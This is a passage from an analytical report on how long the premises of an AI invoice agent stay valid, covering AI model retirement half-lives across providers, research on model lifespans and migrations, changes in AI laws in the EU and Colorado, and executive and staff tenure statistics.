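| OpenAI | o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | Due 11 Dec 2026 | 17.8+ |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 18.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano | 14 Apr 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 18.3 |
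| OpenAI | o1-pro | 19 Mar 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 19.2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Due 11 Dec 2026 | 19.6+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 Apr 2025 | Due 14 Jan 2027 | 19.7+ |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 31 Jan 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 20.7 |

The shutdowns on 23 October are the scheduled ones. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed them as upcoming.

The Kaplan–Meier half-life of the group is 18.2 months. Leaving out the survivors would lower it to 16.6 months. The bias is small here because most of the group has ended, but it can be much larger for newer models. Google's release notes list eight general-purpose text models released since July 2026, and so far Google has withdrawn only Gemini 3.7 Flash, after 56 days. An estimate based only on withdrawn models would therefore put the lifetime of Google's new models at eight weeks.

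The estimated half-life of 18.2 months may be slightly too long, because the calculation treats GPT-5 as an ordinary survivor at 15.9 months, although it has six days left. If OpenAI keeps to all its announced dates, the group's half-life will be 17.5 months.

Model lifetimes need to be counted separately for each provider, because all four Anthropic models lasted 12 or 13 months, while every OpenAI model in the table has lasted almost 16 months or longer.

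The hazard is also far from constant. None of the 20 models ended within their first year, but 12 ended in the following nine months. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 18 months, about seven would have ended in the first year.

That pattern may already be out of date. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash after less than five months and will do the same to Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after its release. By contrast, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted 40 months. If lifetimes keep shrinking, a curve based on older models will overestimate how long newer ones last.

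### Lifespans measured in scientific papers

In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) measured how long researchers keep using a model. The study covered 62 models and 108,514 papers that cited them, and used a language model to separate papers that used a model in their methods from those that only mentioned it. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stayed above half of its peak. Lifespans fell by 23% with each later release year, so a model from 2023 would have about a third of the lifespan of one from 2019.

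The estimates leave out models whose use was still rising, because their peak is not yet known. This could make recent models look short-lived, since only those that peaked early are included. Trišović tested for this by requiring a longer period of observation for each model, and the trend weakened only a little.

Even if the trend is right, it doesn't show how long a provider will serve a model. Use of the 2023 models peaked after about 18 months, less than half the time that OpenAI kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 available. Researchers can also keep running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, long after its use has declined. Falling use could still be an early sign of withdrawal, since OpenAI mentioned "declining usage" when it announced several shutdowns in September 2025. Trišović did not test whether falling use predicts shutdowns.

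*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) compares the publication dates of biomedical papers with the retirement dates of the AI models they mention. The researchers used GPT-4o to find the models named in 61,077 abstracts. They kept 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, from 5,242 papers, and looked up each model's actual or planned retirement date. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model was already retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that mentioned Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after it was retired.

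The 41.6% figure is already too low, because the study counted GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date and OpenAI has since set dates for both. The two models account for 1,426 of the mentions, so the share could now be as high as 58%, depending on when those papers appeared. The study extracted the names with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI is due to remove from its platform in January.

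Wolfrath and colleagues also report a median of 538 days from publication to retirement. This figure covers only models with a known retirement date, so it underestimates the median for all models. The period is also measured from publication, when a model may already be a year or two old.

### What an announced date is worth

Once a provider has announced a model's shutdown date, the deployment's owner no longer needs a survival curve for that model, only an estimate of whether the provider will keep to the date. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 on 11 December 2026, about 16 and 20 months, respectively, after the dates in their names.

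If a provider promises 60 days' notice before retiring a version and has announced nothing today, the version should last at least another 60 days, as long as the provider keeps its promise. An owner who checked OpenAI's page on 13 October 2026 would have expected GPT-4.1 to last until at least mid-April 2027, but the next day OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in mid-January.

Anthropic's "not sooner than" retirement dates have been surprisingly good forecasts, although it presents them only as lower limits. Six of the models with such dates in an early 2026 version of its *Model deprecations* have since reached them.

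| Model | Not sooner than | Retirement | Days after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 (announced) | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 Oct 2026 | None announced by 3 Dec | At least 109 with 60 days' notice |

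Suppose the invoice agent uses Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface. The model's limit is 22 September 2027, so a reasonable forecast is that it will be retired between then and late November 2027. It could last longer, as Haiku 4.5 shows. The forecast is based on six models from one provider in a single year, and Anthropic could change its practice.

Google's dates have been much harder to plan around. In December 2025, *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of Google's deprecations page, listed February 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google later set the date at 31 March, then postponed it to 1 June. A user of Google's developer forum saw both dates and asked, in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, whether the later one was a mistake. A company that rushed to migrate by 31 March would have had two more months.

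The shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Pro was even less predictable. The December 2025 page gave June 2026 as its earliest shutdown date. By May, Google Cloud's *Model versions* gave the date as "Not before October 16, 2026". On 3 August Google removed the shutdown date from its developer documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to those pages. On 18 September Google limited the model to people who had used it before, but said it was not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Google deprecated it six weeks later and, from 1 December, redirected all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

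Other companies pass such dates on to their own customers. Soracom, which offers Gemini models in a service for connected devices, had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro would end on 17 June, but had to publish a correction in May. An owner who gets dates from an intermediary should also look for the original announcement.

The redirect can also change what an agent costs or how it behaves. Google warned that Gemini 4 Carbon, which will answer requests for Gemini 4 Argon, may use more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on complex tasks and take longer. The replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro requires changes to how a program calls tools. The company could log the model version named in each reply, where the provider supplies it, and compare that version with the one the company tested.

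Some model identifiers are designed to point to different versions over time. Google switched gemini-flash-latest to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. In July it clarified that its two weeks' email notice before such a switch applies only to breaking changes. A deployment that uses one of these identifiers cannot rely on premise 1, because the version it receives may change while the company's configuration stays the same.

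### The same model on another platform

A provider's retirement dates may not apply when a customer uses the model through another company. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own retirement schedules.

A platform may stop serving a model earlier or later than the model's developer does. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from a German IT company's AI hosting service, gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic does not plan to retire before 24 July 2027. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from its own interface in February 2026, but Soracom expected to keep using it through Amazon Bedrock until June.

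Retirement dates can differ even between two services from one provider. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another post on Google's forum, a developer found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for the model on Google's business platform but no announced date on the Gemini developer interface. The subject of premise 1 should therefore include the platform as well as the model version.

### Products that go with the models

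A deployment may also depend on the tools a provider builds around its models. OpenAI gave users of its Assistants API, an older interface for building agents, a year's notice before shutting it down on 26 August 2026. It gave six months' notice for the Videos API, which it scheduled to close on 24 September together with the Sora 2 video models. It recommended no replacement for the video products, so a company using them had to find another supplier or give up video generation.

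On 3 June 2026 OpenAI deprecated three more products, with a planned shutdown on 30 November: Agent Builder, a tool for designing agents; Evals, a platform for testing models; and a service that stored reusable prompts. A company that planned to use Evals to compare GPT-5 with its successor would lose the platform 11 days before GPT-5 itself, so it should run the comparison well before the model's deadline.

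Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, have the same shutdown date as their base model. The customer may not be able to train a replacement. OpenAI closed its self-service training to new organisations in May 2026, on the day it notified developers, and active existing customers will lose access on 6 January 2027.

Smaller features can disappear too. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and many programs set it to zero for consistency. Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so requests to that version return an error if they include it. Premise 1 would still be true, but the invoice agent could stop working. If the agent depends on a setting or a provider's product, that dependence needs a separate record.

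### What developers did with the notice

Kim's study suggests that published dates often fail to prompt action in time. Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to code) that mentioned moving away from a retired model or interface. The search found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026, and Kim matched 5,139 of them to official announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people examined a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the results to allow for the errors.

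Of the matched commits, 3,933 concerned models or interfaces that had been shut down. An estimated 82% of the migrations among them came after the shutdown date, and the median migration was 39 days late.

The sample supports a weaker conclusion than Kim's claim that these applications had already started failing. Among the real migrations after a shutdown, the two reviewers classed only 40% as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied old lists. So about a third of all migrations were repairs after the deadline. The study also misses projects that never migrated and those whose developers didn't name the old model in the commit message. Many GitHub projects are experiments, so a company that pays invoices should do better.

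Longer notice of a shutdown was associated with earlier migration. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters, so doubling it cuts them by a little over 60%. The unadjusted figures for individual shutdowns are less clear.

| Notice | What shut down | Migrations after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days | Six Anthropic models or pairs of models | 79% to 98% |
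| 179 to 234 days | Five OpenAI models or pairs of models | 59% to 97% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% |

Six months' notice seems to have helped only modestly, and much of the apparent effect comes from the Assistants API. Kim acknowledges that developers may have planned ahead because moving away from that API meant rewriting a program instead of changing a model's name. All the short notices in the table came from Anthropic and all the long ones from OpenAI, so differences between their customers could also explain part of the result.

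Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash. From February to July 2026, developers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move away from the model, with no rush before or after either the original or the new shutdown date. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, such commits rose to 25 times their earlier weekly level. Kim could not tell whether Google had withdrawn the model gradually or the projects depended on it less.

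Developers who had been through one retirement were no more likely to migrate on time for the next. In the 85 projects that faced at least two, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, though the later ones came sooner after the shutdown. Already being able to switch between providers didn't help with timing either, since 70% of migrations in such software were late.

In 94% of the migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name directly into it. A typical migration was small, but programs with agents or tools needed a median of 63 new lines, compared with six for those that only sent prompts. In about 8% of the real migrations in the sample, the program had hidden the failure. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. The invoice agent could fail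 in a similar way if its software turned a model error into an empty list of invoices, which would look the same as a day with no invoices.

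## Laws and regulations

Premises 6 and 7 of the invoice agent depend on the law: the standard sales tax rate is 20%, and no rule requires a person to approve payments under €1,000. Although official gazettes publish most legal changes with exact dates, the lifetimes of legal premises are often harder to measure than those of software premises, because a legal premise can expire without any change to the text someone is monitoring.

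The simplest case is an amendment or a repeal. If parliament raises the sales tax to 21%, premise 6 expires on the day the new rate takes effect, which may be months after the vote.

A court or an agency can also change what a law means without changing its wording. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates software that "materially influences" certain decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and it lets the state's attorney general adopt rules to clarify that phrase. Such a rule could extend the act to software that falls outside it today, and a program that compares versions of the statute would miss the change because the text would be the same.

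Many laws apply only from a date well after their adoption, and the legislature can move that date. "The duty starts on 2 August 2026" is therefore a separate premise from what the duty requires. A new rule can also end a premise of absence, such as premise 7, without changing any existing text.

A record of a legal premise should name the provision, the date it applies from, and the guidance or judgment the company relies on to interpret it. Otherwise the company will probably watch only the provision for changes.

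### Why the volume of law is a poor guide

People debating regulation in the United States often cite the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules. RegData, a dataset begun at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, instead counts words and phrases that create obligations, such as "shall", "must" and "may not". This count is a better measure of how much the rules demand, but neither number measures how long a given rule lasts.

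A code's page count doesn't show how many of its old rules survive. Suppose a code contains 1,000 rules of equal length. If agencies repeal 100 of them in a year and adopt 100 others, the page count stays the same, although a tenth of the old rules are gone. If they adopt 100 and repeal none, the code grows by 10% and every old rule survives. Yearly totals of new rules don't show how many survive either, because they also include amendments and corrections and don't identify which older rules were amended.

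Work on statutes has the same limitation. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) compares 25 years of federal statutes in the United States and Germany and finds that both grew considerably. They could have grown this much whether the sections that existed at the start changed quickly or slowly. To get a survival curve from the yearly versions, someone would have to follow each section and record when its wording first changed.

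### Agency rules followed one at a time

*Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) tracked revisions to 183 individual rules issued by three US agencies since the mid-1970s. The rules came from four programmes: the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) standards for toxic air pollutants and its rules on chemical testing, the safety standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and broadcasting rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The study found 462 later final rules that modified, added to or retracted part of one of these "parent" rules. The agencies had revised 73% of the parents at least once, often starting before the rule took effect.

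The article doesn't give each rule's dates of adoption and first revision, so it can't provide a survival curve or an exact yearly rate. It does provide a lower bound on the rate if the hazard is assumed to be constant. If agencies revised a share p of the rules and nobody could have tracked any rule for longer than T years, the hazard is at least −ln(1 − p)/T. The table uses a T of 41 years (1975 to 2016), except for the air toxics programme, whose present form dates from a 1990 law.

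| Programme | Parent rules | Revised at least once | Half-life until first revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, air toxics | 81 | 67 (83%) | At most 10 years |
| EPA, chemical testing | 21 | 21 (100%) | No estimate possible |
| OSHA | 40 | 22 (55%) | At most 36 years |
| FCC | 41 | 23 (56%) | At most 35 years |
| All four | 183 | 133 (73%) | At most 22 years |

The true half-lives are shorter, perhaps much shorter, because many of the rules were younger than the age used to calculate the limit. The agencies also differ a lot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the EPA revised its rules more because it had to write them under legal deadlines and may have made more mistakes.

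These half-lives measure the time until a revision of any kind, and many revisions would leave a given premise intact. About a fifth of the revisions were corrections. One OSHA correction changed "of" to "or" in the heading of a table. Another changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, which apparently turned a recommendation into a legal requirement. OSHA called both technical errors. A correction to a regulation can change the law itself, unlike a correction to a footballer's height in Wikidata, which changes only the record. A company that samples a legal changelog therefore has to read the corrections before excluding them.

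The revisions were also unevenly spread. There were 2.5 per parent rule, so about 8% of the rules would have had none if revisions had fallen at random. The actual share was 27%, partly because some rules were newer than others. (The average could be as high as 3.1, because the counts by programme in one of the article's charts add up to 573.) Dividing amendments by rules would therefore make the typical rule look less stable than it is, as it did with the MCP registry.

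Agencies often revise rules without official warning. Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal and invites the public to respond. For another quarter, the public could take part in some other way, such as by objecting after publication. Many changes to the EPA's chemical testing rules began as agreements with manufacturers, and the agency published them a year or more after they took effect. In such cases the gazette's date is a transaction time, which falls long after the premise expired.

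Wagner and colleagues caution that extrapolating from four programmes is hard. None of the four concerns tax or payments, so the owner of the invoice agent shouldn't take a rate from this table.

### Statutes and single provisions

Political scientists have also applied survival analysis to statutes. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how long major US federal laws last before Congress amends them, and linked their durability to political conditions at enactment, such as whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. This could help someone compare two statutes, but it is less useful for assessing a single premise, because Congress can amend a long statute without changing the provision that a deployment relies on.

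For premise 6, the company can count the changes to the provision itself. If the country has changed its standard sales tax rate four times in the past 40 years, the rate of change is 0.1 a year and the half-life is about seven years. With only four changes, the 95% range for the half-life runs from under three years to 25. Premise 7 has no existing provision whose changes the company can count, and the record of new rules on automated payments may be too short to give more than a guess.

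### Proposed rules

A proposed rule gives early warning that a premise may expire, but its text is a poor predictor of what the law will require. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey, March 2026) compared 954 US federal proposals with their final rules. Leahey used software to extract each sentence stating what someone must, must not or may do, and looked for a match in the final rule. About 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. The share was 57% at the Treasury and 19% at the Department of the Interior.

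Agencies mostly deleted or replaced obligations rather than amending them. About 13,700 disappeared, while only about 2,050 survived in modified form. Fewer than 1% of those that survived changed from "must" to "may" or the reverse.

The 32% figure is based on wording, as Leahey acknowledges. If an agency heavily rewrites a sentence but keeps its substance, the change counts as one obligation removed and another added, so more than a third may survive in meaning. But the comparison includes only proposals that led to a final rule, and counting abandoned proposals would lower the share. The figure also doesn't account for how long each proposal was pending, so it is not a rate.

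The final rules contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposal. These made up between two fifths and half of all obligations in the final rules, depending on whether the 32% includes the modified sentences. For premise 7, a proposed requirement that a person approve every automated payment may well disappear before the final rule, but the final rule may also include such a requirement when the proposal did not. The company therefore has to read the final rule in full.

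Proposals probably become more reliable as they near adoption. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to postpone parts of the EU's AI law, and the new dates reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* became law in July. By contrast, a Colorado General Assembly bill to postpone that state's AI law until August 2027 failed, and the legislature chose another date.

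### The timing of legal change

Legal changes are spread unevenly over the year, so a constant hazard is a bad approximation over short periods. Suppose a country changes its sales tax rate once every ten years on average, and always on 1 January. A premise about the rate confirmed on 2 January is almost certain to hold until the end of the year, but one confirmed on 30 December has a 10% chance of expiring within two days. A constant hazard gives the right risk over a year but implies a risk of only about 0.05% for those two days.

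Legislative calendars also affect when a premise about the law is likely to expire. Colorado's legislature holds its regular session in the first months of the year, so its statutes seldom change in the autumn. But it can meet in special session, and it used one in August 2025 to postpone its AI law.

Some provisions have a sunset clause, which sets the date they end. Under the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, if a fix seems possible. That subsection expires on 1 January 2030. Germany's cut in sales tax from 19% to 16% was set to last for the second half of 2020, and it ended on schedule. A company should record such a date as the latest the premise can last under present law, because the legislature may still end the provision sooner or extend it.

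Wagner and colleagues found no rise in revisions to OSHA rules in the two years after a new president took office. They did find a spike in 1986, which they attribute to a new agency head with a particular interest in toxic exposure. But their chart covers only revisions that went through notice and comment, about 26 over several decades, and a real effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample. A change of government could also matter more for legislation than for technical safety rules.

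Scheduled reviews were a poor guide to when rules would be revised. US law requires agencies to review many rules every ten years, and presidents since Jimmy Carter have ordered further reviews. Yet more than 99% of the revisions in the study seem to have had other causes, such as accidents, petitions from industry and court rulings.

### How the start dates of two AI laws moved

Suppose the wholesale company also uses an AI agent to rank job applicants in the European Union and in Colorado. Both places adopted laws in 2024 that covered such systems and set start dates well in advance.

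The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses that includes employment, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates. Colorado's governor signed an AI act in May 2024 with a start date of 1 February 2026. *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved that date to 30 June 2026, and the Colorado General Assembly replaced the whole act before then.

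| Duties | Old start date | New start date | Amendment signed or published | Days before the old date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | 1 Feb 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 | 28 Aug 2025 | 157 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | 30 Jun 2026 | 1 Jan 2027, for a narrower act | 14 May 2026 | 47 |
| EU, sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | 24 Jul 2026 | 9 |
| EU, AI in regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | 24 Jul 2026 | 374 |

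When the EU act entered into force, a forecaster would have estimated that the company had two years to prepare its hiring agent. The delay extended that to three years and four months. It also gives providers 16 more months to qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

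Pushing every date back by the same amount would also have been wrong, because the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as the timeline from FPF (2026), a data policy think tank, shows. The amendment also added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and these have applied since 2 December 2026. It also weakened a duty that was already in force, so that companies must now only take measures to support understanding of AI among staff who work with it, rather than ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

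In Colorado, the forecast would have been wrong about the law's content as well as its date. The 2024 act required developers of high-risk systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement focuses on telling people when software influences a decision about them, and letting them correct their data and ask for a human review. A company that spent 2025 building a compliance programme around the first act would have had to redo part of it.

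On a literal reading of the replacement act, it is unclear what law applied in the second half of 2026. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, apart from some provisions that mainly concern rule-making, and it contains no clause that suspends the 2024 act's start date of 30 June 2026. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, nonetheless describes the 2024 act as repealed just under two months before it was to take effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the January date.

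As premises, Colorado's two start dates lasted about 15 months and 8 months, and the EU's lasted almost two years. All of these dates were moved before they arrived, including the EU's second date, which is still in the future. The two laws were chosen as examples because their dates had moved, so these lifetimes can't be used to estimate a general rate of expiry.

Forecasters could have seen signs of both delays. The European Union said it delayed because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, as were the national authorities that were to supervise them. Anyone could have checked on either well before 2026, and the same checks apply to the new date of 2 December 2027. In Colorado, Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025), another law firm's note, explained that the first delay was meant to give legislators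 time to consider substantive amendments in 2026. From then on, forecasters should have treated 30 June as provisional and given it much less weight than an ordinary start date.

Acting on such a forecast is riskier than making it. The EU's negotiators reached their deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). The postponement took legal effect only on 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August. Until then the company still had to be ready for the old deadline. If it had stopped preparing in May and the postponement had taken effect a week later than it did, its hiring agent would have been operating illegally. Preparing for a deadline that is then postponed costs money, but much of the work may still be useful later.

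Colorado's second change came much faster. Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, lists the bill as under deliberation on 1 May 2026, passed on 12 May and signed on 14 May. A company that checked on the last day of each month would have found no bill on 30 April and a signed act on 31 May.

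## People, reporting lines and suppliers

No public notice would announce Ruth Keller's move to another department, so the wholesale company has to use the careers of similar people to estimate how long premise 8 will hold. National surveys record how long employees have been with their employer, and executive search firms count how often large companies change their top executives. For premise 10, that Harbour Packaging is in business, official tables give the share of businesses still open at each age. Most of these figures overstate how long the premise will last, because the arrangement the agent relies on can end while the employee stays with the company or the supplier stays in business.

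### Tenure so far, remaining and completed

Keller's completed tenure will run from the day she joined the company to the day she leaves. The company wants to know how much of it remains. A survey of employed people can measure only their tenure so far, while records of people who have left give completed tenures.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure Summary* (2026) reports that American employees had a median tenure of 4.1 years in January 2026, and people in management occupations 6.1 years. These figures count only the time served so far, so they don't give the full length of a typical job. If people join at a constant rate and the mix of long and short stays doesn't change, the median tenure so far also estimates the median tenure remaining.

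Suppose a department hires two people a year, one who stays two years and one who stays ten, with start dates spread evenly over the calendar. On any day it employs two short stayers and ten long stayers. Today is equally likely to fall at any point in a person's stay, so the time already served and the time remaining have the same distribution.

| Measure | Years |
|---|---|
| Median tenure so far | 4.0 |
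| Median tenure remaining | 4.0 |
| Average completed tenure of those who leave | 6.0 |
| Average completed tenure of those employed today | 8.7 |

The last two rows differ because long stayers make up half of hires but five sixths of current staff. In general, if S(t) is the survival curve for completed tenures and μ is their average, a current employee's tenure so far and tenure remaining both have the density S(t)/μ.

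According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 20.6% of employees had been with their employer for a year or less. By the same symmetry, about 20.6% of a steady population will leave within the next year. If people left at a constant rate with a half-life of 4.1 years, only 15.6% would leave, so they seem to leave at a higher rate early in a job.

The result holds for a group but is little help in estimating how much longer a person will stay once their tenure so far is known. In the example, someone who has served nine years has exactly one left. Gott's rule relies on the same symmetry, and Caves's objection to that rule applies here too.

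It also fails when the population isn't steady. A company that has doubled its staff in the past year has a median tenure so far of about a year at most, however long its people intend to stay. A hiring freeze pushes the median up. The national median has been fairly stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Median years of tenure with current employer* gives 4.6 years for 2014 and between 3.9 and 4.2 for every survey from 2016 to 2024.

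Tenure so far is a less reliable estimate of remaining tenure for subgroups. Employees aged 55 to 64 had a median of 9.6 years, but many of them will retire well before serving another 9.6. The figure of 6.1 years for managers is probably also too long an estimate of the time they have left. *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years*, an article on an Oregon labour-market site, points out that the survey counts all of a manager's years with the employer, including any before the promotion. People therefore enter the group with years already served.

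### Why an organisation chart changes faster

Premise 8 can expire while Keller still works at the company. She could move to another post, or keep her post but lose her authority over large invoices when someone changes the approval limits. A tenure survey would record neither change.

There is little public data on such moves. The American survey covers changes of employer, not of role, and there seems to be no official table of how often middle managers change posts or companies change reporting lines. The best substitute is search firms' counts of how often the most senior posts at large companies change hands.

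Fortune's *Turnover for S&P 500 CFOs tops 17% this year* (2025) reports that 17.8% of chief financial officers (CFOs) in the S&P 500 changed in 2024, and that the rate had been between 17% and 17.8% for four years. Russell Reynolds Associates' *When the Stakes Rise* counts 106 new CFOs in the index in 2025, or about 21% of the posts, up from 89 the year before. Assuming a constant hazard, half of the CFOs would be replaced within 3.9 years at the 2024 rate and 3.3 years at the 2025 rate. CFO Dive reports that 11% of companies in global indices hired a new CFO in the first half of 2026, compared with 10% a year earlier, so there is little sign of a slowdown.

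The half-life of a CFO's post is therefore a little over half the 6.1 years from the tenure survey. Part of the gap arises because people can change posts without changing employers, but CFOs of listed companies also face pressure from investors that Keller doesn't. Three to six years is a reasonable starting range for her.

Search firms also publish average completed tenures, but these are poor forecasts. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* reports that chief executives who left in the first half of 2026 had served 9.0 years on average, compared with 6.6 in the first half of 2025. Expected tenure is unlikely to have risen by a third in a year. The average covers only the 101 people who left in those six months, and it rises whenever several long-serving executives retire together. Averages also hide wide variation. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) gives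 an average tenure of 8.5 years for a broader index, yet nearly 40% of the American chief executives who left in 2025 had served less than five.

Turnover rates are better for forecasting because they count recent departures against all the posts that could have changed hands. In a steady population, the average completed tenure equals one divided by the turnover rate, so each can be used to check the other. For CFOs in the global indices, the 2024 turnover rate of 15.1% implies an average tenure of 6.6 years, while Russell Reynolds Associates found 5.8. The two figures agree only roughly, perhaps because companies often appoint an interim CFO between two permanent ones.

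The same reports show how often people change posts without leaving the company. Of the 32 chief executives whom S&P 500 companies appointed in the first half of 2026, 28 were internal appointments. Four of those came from the board, so the other 24 presumably moved up from another job in the company. Each move ended a premise of the form "this person holds that post", and filling the vacancy may have ended another. In the wider group that Spencer Stuart followed, 60% of new chief executives in 2025 were internal appointments.

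A reporting line usually changes sooner than either person leaves their post. "Keller reports to the head of finance, Anna Vogt" expires when either of them changes post. If each does so independently at a rate of 0.2 a year, the line expires at a rate of 0.4 a year, so its half-life is 1.7 years, compared with 3.5 years for one person staying in post. Reorganisations shorten it further, since a company can move Keller's team under another manager while everyone keeps the same job. An agent that escalates problems to "Keller's manager" should therefore look up the name each time.

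A new chief executive can be an early warning that the CFO will change too. Russell Reynolds Associates finds that this often happens soon afterwards, as the new chief executive may want a different kind of partner or someone familiar. The firm sells advice on succession and gives no figure for how often this happens. Still, a new CFO's arrival is easy to notice, and it would be a sensible time to confirm every approver below that post.

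### A company's own rate from directory snapshots

The company can fill the gap in the public data if it keeps dated copies of its staff directory. Suppose the copy from 1 November 2025 lists 120 managers, each with a post, a supervisor and an approval limit. A clerk looks up each manager in the copy from 1 November 2026 and counts the entries that no longer hold. If x of n premises expired over I years, the rate is −ln(1 − x/n)/I, as with the monthly checks of the document reader.

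| Premise about each manager | Expired, out of 120 | Rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for the company | 13 | 0.11 | 6.0 years |
| Holds the same post | 24 | 0.22 | 3.1 years |
| Holds the same post with the same approval authority | 30 | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| Holds the same post and reports to the same manager | 48 | 0.51 | 1.4 years |

The numbers are invented, but their order follows from how the premises fail. Every premise after the first fails whenever the person leaves and can also fail in other ways, so its half-life must be shorter than the first's. If a company used the first row's half-life for premise 8 instead of the third row's, it would expect Keller's authority to last two and a half times as long.

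The clerk should leave out corrections and new titles for the same work. The directory may be the wrong source for approval authority, because many companies record it in the payment system's permission settings or in a signed list of delegations. Those companies should save dated copies of those records as well.

Monthly copies are better than yearly ones, which miss anyone who gained an authority in January and lost it in June.

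The standard error is larger than the number of expiries suggests if many of them had the same cause. If 20 of the 48 broken reporting lines came from a single reorganisation in March, the company has learned little about how often reorganisations happen. It should report the expiry rate with and without those 20, and check older organisation charts for how many years passed between earlier reorganisations.

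A company with no old copies of its staff directory can make a first estimate if the current one shows when each person started in their present role. In a steady company, the median time in role so far estimates the median time remaining. This is better than the national tenure data because it measures time in the role, although a recent reorganisation would reset many start dates and make the estimate too short. Saving a copy of the directory every month from then on takes almost no effort.

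### Four ways to lose a supplier

Premise 10 expires if Harbour Packaging closes or another firm absorbs it. The agent also depends on software suppliers, and the premises about their products can expire even when the suppliers are doing well.

| Event | What happens | Counted in business survival tables? | Where the date appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | The supplier stops trading, and any service it runs stops too | Yes | Company register, insolvency notices |
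| Acquisition | A new owner continues, changes or ends the service | Only in some cases | Press announcement, company register |
| Withdrawal of one product | The supplier carries on without the product | No | Deprecation notice |
| Changed terms | The product remains, with a new price, usage limit or condition | No | Contract notice, often an email |

Each event should be counted separately because the company would respond differently to each. If a supplier closes, the company needs a new one at once, but if a supplier is acquired, the company may only need to update the bank account number it pays. Paul Mertens should examine requests to change an account number with suspicion, since fraudsters also send them.

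### How closure depends on age

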